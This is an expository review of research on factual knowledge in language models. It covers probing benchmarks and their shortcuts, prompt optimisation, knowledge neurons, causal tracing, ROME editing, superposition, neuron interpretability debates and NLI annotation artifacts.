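Someone who has never heard of Anatoly Alexine could reasonably guess Moscow, because Anatoly is a common Russian name. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) found that BERT often seemed to guess from names in this way. It correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

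To measure the effect, they first removed questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as the manufacturer of the Apple Watch. Then, for several relations involving people, they asked BERT about each part of the person's name. In Alexine's case, the question would be "Anatoly is a common name in the following city: ___", and they would remove the fact if Moscow was among the top three answers.

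On Google-RE and T-REx combined, BERT-large's score fell from 30.6 to 24.6 per cent after the first filtering step and to 23.0 after the second. In another version of the test, Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a vector derived largely from Wikipedia's text and links. With these vectors, filtering lowered BERT-base's score by less than one point, compared with nine points when it had the names, so the removed questions were easy mainly because of the names. But the filter removes every fact BERT could have guessed from the name, including any it had also stored.

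### Negated and misleading sentences

Ettinger's small test had shown that BERT completes "A robin is not a ___" with "bird". Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, negated almost 43,000 LAMA sentences. They also put a misleading word, which they call a misprime, in front of sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly. These are its answers for Alexine:

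| Input | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___ | Moscow (30%) | Kiev (20%) |
| Anatoly Alexine was not born in the city of ___ | Moscow (30%) | Kiev (22%) |
| Kiev? Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___ | Kiev (almost 100%) | Moscow (0.2%) |

When the prompts were negated, BERT-large's first answer stayed the same for only 20 per cent of birthplaces, compared with 45 per cent of T-REx's many-to-one facts. In most cases, though, the ranking of all candidate words hardly changed.

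Misprimes had a much stronger effect. When a random word was placed before each of 386 birthplace questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, the model got 11.7 per cent of them wrong. The error rate rose to 44.7 per cent when the added word was a city that was the right answer for someone else, and to 99.5 per cent when it was a wrong city that BERT-large had ranked highly. Putting twenty neutral sentences such as "Good to know." between the misprime and the question reduced this last figure only to 98.4 per cent.

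Kassner and Schütze suspect that BERT matches the input to similar sentences instead of recalling facts. But a word at the start of a text often occurs again, so training a model to predict text could also teach it to repeat that word. The experiment shows that one word can easily change BERT's answer. This is a serious weakness in a source of facts, but the network may still contain the fact.

### When the template determines the answer

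Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested how much the subject matters at all. They built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as T-REx but with every possible answer to a relation equally frequent. BERT-large's predictions barely adjusted:

| | LAMA (T-REx) | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
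| Facts covered by the five most common predictions | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Precision at one | 30.4% | 16.5% |

Cao and colleagues then masked the subject too. For Alexine, the input would become "___ was born in ___", and a high probability for Moscow in the second blank would mean that the template had supplied much of the answer. In more than half of the relations, the predictions without a subject correlated above 0.6 with those for real subjects. They call this guided guessing, in which the template sets the likely answers and the subject has only a moderate influence.

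Their results also provide some evidence in BERT's favour. Always giving the most common answer would score 22.0 per cent on LAMA but only 1.7 per cent on WIKI-UNI. BERT-large beat this baseline by 8 points on LAMA and 15 on WIKI-UNI, so the subject clearly affects its answers, although part of that influence may again come from the subject's name.

### One fact in several wordings

If BERT has stored Alexine's birthplace, it should also answer "Moscow" for "Anatoly Alexine is native to ___" and "Anatoly Alexine is a ___-born person". *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 such paraphrases for 38 relations. With these three wordings, BERT-large gave Adriaan Pauw's birthplace as Amsterdam, which is correct, then Madagascar, then Luxembourg.

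Their consistency score is the share of pairs of paraphrases that get the same answer, right or wrong. A relation with *n* paraphrases has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs for each subject. The three answers for Pauw form three pairs, none of which match, so the score is zero. If two of the answers had been Amsterdam, the score would be one third.

Elazar and colleagues made the test easier by letting the models choose only among the correct objects of each relation, so that a birthplace had to be a place. BERT-large's consistency was still only 61.1 per cent. Its accuracy depends heavily on the rule for counting a fact:

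- 65.7 per cent if at least one paraphrase gets the right answer
- 48.1 per cent with LAMA's original template
- 29.5 per cent if every paraphrase gets the right answer

The first rule gives the model several chances to guess correctly, and the last lets one awkward sentence disqualify a fact. Always choosing the most common object would score about 23 per cent under all three. RoBERTa-large scored lower than BERT-large on every measure despite having much more training data, which the researchers suggest may be because Wikipedia made up a smaller share of that data. Training BERT-base to give matching answers on three relations raised its consistency on 25 others from 58.2 to 64.0 per cent.

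### Searching for better prompts

Petroni and colleagues regarded LAMA as a lower bound on what a model knows, since another template might retrieve facts that theirs missed. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues looked for better templates. They took wordings from Wikipedia sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a known fact, and paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. They then used a separate set of facts to choose the best, and called the resulting collection LPAQA.

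The best single prompts raised BERT-base's score on T-REx from 31.1 to 34.1 per cent, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 39.6 per cent. The combination raised BERT-large's score from 32.3 to 43.9 per cent. A one-word change from "plays in" to "plays at" in the template for a footballer's position added 23 points, and "who converted to" scored 60 points higher than "is affiliated with the ... religion".

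*AutoPrompt* (2020) dropped the requirement that prompts make sense. It starts with a row of placeholder tokens between the subject and the blank, and uses gradients to find replacements that make the correct objects more likely. For citizenship, the result included the words "badminton pieces internationally representing". This method reached 42.2 per cent with BERT-base. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went further with OptiPrompt, which replaces the words of the prompt with freely adjustable vectors. It keeps BERT frozen and adjusts the vectors on 800 facts per relation to minimise

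$$L_r=-\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D_r}\log P\left(o\mid t_r(s)\right)$$

where *Dᵣ* is the set of training facts for the relation. This raised the score to 48.6 per cent.

### Prompts that learn the answers

Zhong and colleagues showed that training facts can help a great deal with test questions, even when none of those facts are in the test. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on the same facts and with no language model, got 24.6 per cent of LAMA right. It scored 62.0 per cent on manufacturers, because it learned that names containing "BMW" go with BMW, and 59.6 per cent on memberships, because organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA.

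Optimised prompts could pick up such patterns too. OptiPrompt got some facts right even with a randomly initialised BERT, which cannot have stored any. AutoPrompt scored zero in that test, but with the pretrained BERT, its prompt for "position held" produced "bishop" for every subject. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks had already shown the same problem in probes.

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy facts, which the word-counting classifier or a retrained BERT with random weights or word vectors could predict, and hard ones, which none of these could:

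| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten prompts by almost 27 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its gain is poor evidence of stored knowledge. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on the hard facts is more convincing, though Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that other patterns in the training facts might predict some of the hard facts too.

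Cao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by removing the subject from each prompt and comparing the distribution of the model's answers with that of the correct answers in LAMA. Prompts scored better when the two distributions were closer. For the place where a person worked, the template "used to work in" scored 11.0 per cent and "was born in" scored 40.3 per cent. The second template is about a different fact, but the cities the model predicts from it happen to match the distribution of correct answers more closely.

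### Answering questions without documents

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, moved from single words to ordinary questions. They used T5, an encoder-decoder that learned to restore missing stretches of text and can therefore write answers of any length. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers but gave it no documents to search, a task they call closed-book question answering. The table gives the percentage of answers that match the reference:

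| Model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| The same, after more training on masked names and dates | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| Best system that searches documents | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |

Larger models did better on every dataset. The scores are too low because the test rejects correct answers given in a different form. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 rejected answers from Natural Questions by hand and found that only 62 per cent were definitely wrong. For a question about where the United States launches space shuttles from, the test accepted "Florida" but not a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center. After correcting for such cases, they estimated T5's accuracy at 57.8 per cent.

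As with optimised prompts, fine-tuning may teach a model which answers are common. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reported less encouraging results for BART, another encoder-decoder, which had difficulty both memorising details and using them afterwards to answer questions.

### Stored but not recalled

Questions about common facts no longer distinguish the best models well. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) notes that these models' answers increasingly agree, and focuses instead on rare facts on which sources give different accounts. LAMA, by contrast, allowed only one correct answer in each test.

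Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They distinguish facts that a model has encoded from facts that it knows. Let *g*(*q*) be the share of correct answers when a model answers question *q* eight times, leaving out the few answers that cannot be graded. Then

$$\text{encoded: } g(q)>0.5\ \text{ for at least one } q\in E,\qquad \text{known: } g(q)>0.5\ \text{ for every } q\in Q$$

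*E* contains two tasks that begin with the original Wikipedia text up to the answer, typically about 100 words. *Q* contains four questions without that text, with two differently worded questions in each direction. For example, a question in one direction is where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent. The best models had encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Models also did worse on reversed questions, but not when they could choose from a list of answers. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

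The definitions account for some of the gap between encoding and recall. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each question, it would pass at least one of two 99 per cent of the time, but all four only 66 per cent. The Wikipedia text may also help a model to infer the answer. Calderon and colleagues removed facts that seemed easy to guess, but Cao's group had found that added context helped BERT mainly by giving away the answer, sometimes indirectly. Neither effect easily explains why failures are concentrated on rare facts and reversed questions, so the evidence for a real problem with recall is good, though the exact percentages are less certain.

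### Correct answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for unexpressed facts in the hidden states of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Instead of grading one answer, they measured how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones:

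$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

Two correct answers, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and three wrong ones make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If a score ranks the correct answer above the wrong one in five of those pairs, *K* = 0.83.

They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with an internal score from a linear probe trained on other questions to recognise correct answers from the hidden states. The internal score gave a higher *K* in all three models, by 40 per cent on average, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy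 by 12 per cent relative to the model's usual answer.

The comparison somewhat favours the internal score because only the probe had training examples. It could have learned patterns like those Zhong and colleagues found, although Gekhman and colleagues chose relations whose answers are hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording for each question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a different prompt would elicit some facts that seem accessible only from the hidden states.

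## Feed-forward layers as memories and what single neurons do

Fill-in-the-blank tests show which facts a model can produce but not where the network stores them. The feed-forward layers are an obvious candidate because they have about twice as many parameters as the attention heads. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed that each neuron in these layers is a small memory that responds to a pattern in the text and adds matching information to the hidden state.

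### A feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

Without its offsets, a feed-forward layer computes *f*(*xW*₁)*W*₂. Call column *i* of *W*₁ the key *kᵢ* and row *i* of *W*₂ the value *vᵢ*. Both are as long as the hidden state *x*. For the 3,072 neurons in a layer of BERT-base, the same computation is then

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{3072}f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Each neuron multiplies the hidden state by its key to get a match score. Applying *f* to this score determines how much of the neuron's value the layer adds. Here is the calculation for two invented neurons and the hidden state (1, 2), with an *f* that sets negative scores to exactly zero:

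| Neuron | Key | Value | Match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 + 2 = 3 | (0, 3) |
| 2 | (2, −0.5) | (3, −1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | (3, −1) |

The layer's output is (3, 2), and the residual connection adds it to the input to give (4, 4). For the hidden state (1, −1), the first neuron's match is 0 and the second's is 2.5, so the layer's output, (7.5, −2.5), comes from the second neuron alone.

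This is almost the formula for attention, with the hidden state as the query. But attention computes its keys and values from the other tokens in the text, while a feed-forward layer's keys and values are fixed after training. The feed-forward layer's match scores also don't have to add up to 1.

### What makes a neuron fire

Geva and colleagues tested this idea on a 16-layer decoder trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled 10 neurons per layer and measured how strongly each responded to every prefix of every sentence in the training data. For each neuron, graduate students then looked at the 25 prefixes with the strongest response and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

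The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. These patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the openings, depending on the layer. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. One neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 5 mostly to text ending in "press", whether the word referred to pressing a button or to newspapers. From layer 10 upwards most patterns were semantic. One neuron in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows, though the texts had no particular words in common.

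Geva and colleagues found support for this difference in a second test, in which they removed one word from the examples that most strongly activated each of 1,600 neurons. Removing the last word generally weakened the response more than removing the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers.

The order from shallow to semantic patterns matches the rough trend that probing studies found in BERT. The evidence that the neurons are interpretable is weaker, because only one student judged each neuron, three out of 25 examples is a low threshold, and the study did not run the same test on random directions. The 25 examples that activate a neuron most strongly are also little evidence of what it does on other inputs.

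### What a neuron adds

If a neuron's key matches a pattern, its value might promote the word that usually comes next. To test this, Geva and colleagues used the model's output step, as in the logit lens, to convert each value into a probability for every word. They compared the top word with the word that followed the neuron's strongest example.

In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5 per cent, which is thousands of times better than guessing from a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens but still a small minority of neurons. Some neurons fit the theory well. One in layer 15 had "part" as its top word, and "part" followed in 92 per cent of its 50 strongest examples, such as "owing in large". For 46 of the 100 values that gave their top word the highest probability, that word followed at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest examples.

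"Memory" is a fair description of a layer's formula, but most predictions come from adding up hundreds of neurons. For a typical input, 10 to 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the top word of the combined output differed from the top word of every individual neuron. When it did match a neuron's top word, the word was often very common or the input very short.

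### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts. They gave BERT-base prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each neuron at the masked position by raising its activation gradually from zero to its normal value *w̄* and adding up the effect on the correct answer's probability *P*:

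$$\text{Attr}(w)=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha=P(\bar w)-P(0)$$

The second equality holds because only one neuron changes, so the small effects add up to the total effect. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.52 with the neuron set to zero, the score is 0.08. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

A high score could also come from a neuron that responds to the wording of a prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine paraphrases of each fact, taken from ParaRel, and kept only neurons that scored highly for most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is small because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five.

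Pairs of facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only because they were highly active changed the probability by less than 2 per cent in both cases.

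These effects partly result from how the neurons were chosen, since the score selects those whose removal lowers the probability. The effects are also limited. A drop of 29 per cent would reduce a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, so other parts of the network evidently supply much of the answer.

Text from the web provides a more independent test. The neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when the text contained both the subject and the masked answer, and 0.019 when it contained the subject but a random word was masked. A neuron that merely promoted the answer would also show this difference. But in Dai and colleagues' examples, the neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and weakly to a sentence about Dublin as an iconic destination in Ireland. These few examples suggest, but do not establish, that the neurons also respond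 to the relation.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the values of these neurons. They subtracted the word vector of the old answer and added eight times the vector of a new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. To erase a whole relation, they set the values of 20 neurons to zero. Erasing the place-of-birth relation raised BERT's perplexity on it from 1,450 to 2,996, but raised perplexity on other relations by only 1.1 per cent.

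### Tracing a fact through GPT

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned to decoders and looked for whole layers instead of neurons. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers save all its hidden states.
2. They add random noise to the word vectors of "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer identify the subject and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
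3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved hidden state, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

In one example, noise reduced this probability from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one hidden state raised it to 0.47, that state would be enough to recover about half the loss.

Noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) gave the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

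Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers add facts about the Space Needle when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. On this account, a fact in the feed-forward layers affects the answer only if attention can retrieve it. A 2023 study by Geva and others also describes recall as a series of steps.

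### Writing a new fact into one matrix

To test their account, Meng and colleagues tried to write false facts into a single feed-forward layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix *W* as a memory in which the key is the activation pattern of all the layer's neurons, not the weights of one neuron as in Geva's version. The key *k*⁎ for the Space Needle is the average pattern at the last token of its name over many contexts. The value *v*⁎ is a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output. The researchers find it by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

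$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

*C* describes how neuron activations vary together in Wikipedia text, and dividing by it makes the edit smaller along the directions most common in ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by *k*⁎ gives *Ŵk*⁎ = *v*⁎, so the edited layer returns exactly the new value for the Space Needle.

The formula also shows how an edit can affect other subjects. If we ignore *C*, an edit that changes the output for the key (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (0, 2) adds (−2, 2) to that output. A subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, but one with the similar key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60 per cent of the change, (−1.2, 1.2).

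Meng and colleagues measured such side effects with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. The first two columns below show how often GPT-2 XL assigned the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often it still assigned the true answer the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
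|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well on all three. Dai's method hardly worked on this model. That counts against the idea that a few neurons store a fact, though the evidence is weaker because Dai and colleagues developed the method for BERT. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he worked with "a fellow physician" but still described another physicist as before.

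Volunteers found text from models edited with ROME less fluent than text from the limited fine-tuning method, though more consistent with the new fact. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is doesn't change its answer about which landmark is in Seattle. This fits the later finding by Calderon and colleagues that models do worse on reversed questions.

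### Tracing does not show where to edit

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle layers as confirmation that facts are stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this claim on individual facts instead of comparing averages. They applied causal tracing to 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly and edited each one at nine layers.

Edits did not work best at the layers where tracing had the largest effect, although they should have if tracing finds where a fact is stored. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8. Such edits are usually made in layers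 4 to 9, and they worked there even for the many facts that tracing placed elsewhere.

One reason for caution is that ROME achieved over 96 per cent of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing also predicted little when they used other editing methods or tried to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them. Tracing never explained more than about 3 per cent of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained. The largest effect came from an artificial task in which they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise used in tracing.

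They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added. Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any middle layer could hold any fact. Causal tracing can still show where information passes through the network, and it correctly identified the subject's last token as the best place to edit. But a successful edit is poor evidence that the original fact was stored in the same place, and this objection also applies to Dai's edits of BERT.

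*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) raised a different doubt by finding the same neuron patterns for grammar, such as agreement, as for facts, such as capital cities. The method used to find these neurons may therefore be detecting whatever makes a particular word more likely, whether or not a fact is involved.

### Ranking neurons, and an illusion in BERT

Other researchers started from a linguistic property and looked for the neurons that represent it. In 2019 and 2020, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues ranked neurons by the absolute value of their weights in a linear probe. They used "neuron" to mean a single number in a hidden state. If a probe for verbs gives three neurons weights of 2.0, −1.5 and 0.1, the first two rank highest. As in other probing work, a neuron can help the probe without affecting the model's predictions. The probe may also split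 the weight between two neurons that carry the same information, or ignore one of them.

Interpreting a neuron from the texts that activate it most strongly has another weakness. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, in which a neuron seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another. A dataset can only show the behaviour that its texts trigger. A neuron that responds to lists, for example, could look like a cooking neuron in a set of recipes and a sports neuron in a set of team sheets. Geva's students saw only Wikipedia sentences, so their descriptions could have the same problem.

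Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this result among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons. Other reasons were that neurons responded to unrelated inputs, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. A well-known example in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves several neurons.

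Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, have to represent three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. A concept's value is the dot product of the activations and that concept's direction, with negative results set to zero. If only "car" is present, the value is 1 for "car" and 0 for the others. If "cat" and "car" are both present, each has a value of 0.5. The network can represent three concepts with two neurons, as long as few are present at once, but neither neuron stands for a single concept.

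Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations *x* from a much longer list of features *a*, few of which are active at a time. In the usual form,

$$a=\text{ReLU}(W_ex+b),\qquad \hat x=W_da,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

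ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first part of the loss measures the error of the reconstruction *x̂*, and the second penalises active features. In the example, a successful autoencoder would learn one feature each for "cat", "car" and "tax".

But the reconstruction is imperfect. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. An explanation based on such features may therefore leave out much of what the original model does.

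The features also had less of an advantage over neurons than researchers had assumed. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports this result for the keys and values that Geva described. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace the circuits behind a model's behaviour.

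### Ninety per cent of neurons with one main job

In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. Neurons in many newer models can activate strongly in either the positive or the negative direction, so the essay counts each sign, or "pole", separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

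Earlier figures were far lower. In a 2023 study by Anthropic, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project of the same year, which Cammarata started, counted about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. Results for InceptionV1, an image model common in early interpretability research, support this view. Researchers first found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In a version with a modified architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

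According to Cammarata, most apparent mixtures develop when a neuron gradually extends to related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. This could also explain some of the illusion in BERT, because a dataset without the Titanic would make the second neuron look like one for voyages.

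As Cammarata acknowledges, the 90 per cent figure depends on how broadly one defines a job and how many weak activations one includes. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on such judgements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the selected networks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.

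Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with predictions based on its description, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

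*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, extended the first measurement to 23 models. With the same 2.9 per cent limit on the rise in loss, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. So even if every neuron is readable, a full explanation of one prediction may become longer as models grow. The reply did not test the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

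### Judging neurons by what they add

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, studied a neuron's output rather than its inputs. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same value vector, whatever makes it fire. They interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the lens as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It has the same purpose as Geva's conversion of values into words, but uses an average of how small changes in a layer affect later computation.

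One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It has the same effect in both cases, though its inputs make it look polysemantic. In Shone and Dunlap's sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions by changing sign. The result also depends on the lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that noise from some text positions distorts the lens's average.

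They also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Geva and colleagues had found that values in the lower ten layers predicted almost nothing, and suspected that those layers represent words differently. The newer result suggests that their simple conversion may have missed some of the meaning, although the two studies used very different models.

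Researchers at Anthropic held different views. Three months earlier, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) had described neurons as polysemantic and learned features as the remedy. They studied a one-layer model, and some of the disagreement may come from differences between very small and large networks.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This supports part of Dai's account, because individual neurons do contribute recognisable pieces of a fact. But it contradicts the idea that a handful of neurons contain the whole fact, and it helps explain why BERT kept most of its confidence when Dai and colleagues switched off about four neurons.

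In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to examine models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Neurons were also useful for detecting harmful text. They generally worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

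## Shortcuts that challenge sets exposed in fine-tuned models

A fine-tuned model can reach the right answer through a shortcut, a rule that happens to work on its test data, much as BERT guesses birthplaces from names. Ordinary test sets rarely reveal shortcuts because their examples come from the same source as the training examples and usually have the same flaws. Researchers therefore build challenge sets, on which a suspected shortcut often fails.

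Much of this research used natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying how the first sentence in a pair, the premise, relates to the second, the hypothesis. The premise can entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither, in which case the pair is neutral.

### Answers without the premise

Two of the largest NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), have about a million examples between them. Online workers wrote the hypotheses. They were given a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67.0 per cent of SNLI's test examples and 53.9 per cent of MNLI's, while always choosing the most common label would score only about 35 per cent on either.

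The workers evidently had habits. To contradict a premise, they often added a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write a neutral hypothesis, they tended to add a purpose, such as saying that a woman was selling bamboo sticks to support her family. To write an entailed one, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". Length was also a clue, since half of SNLI's hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose sample entailment changed dogs in a field to animals outdoors.

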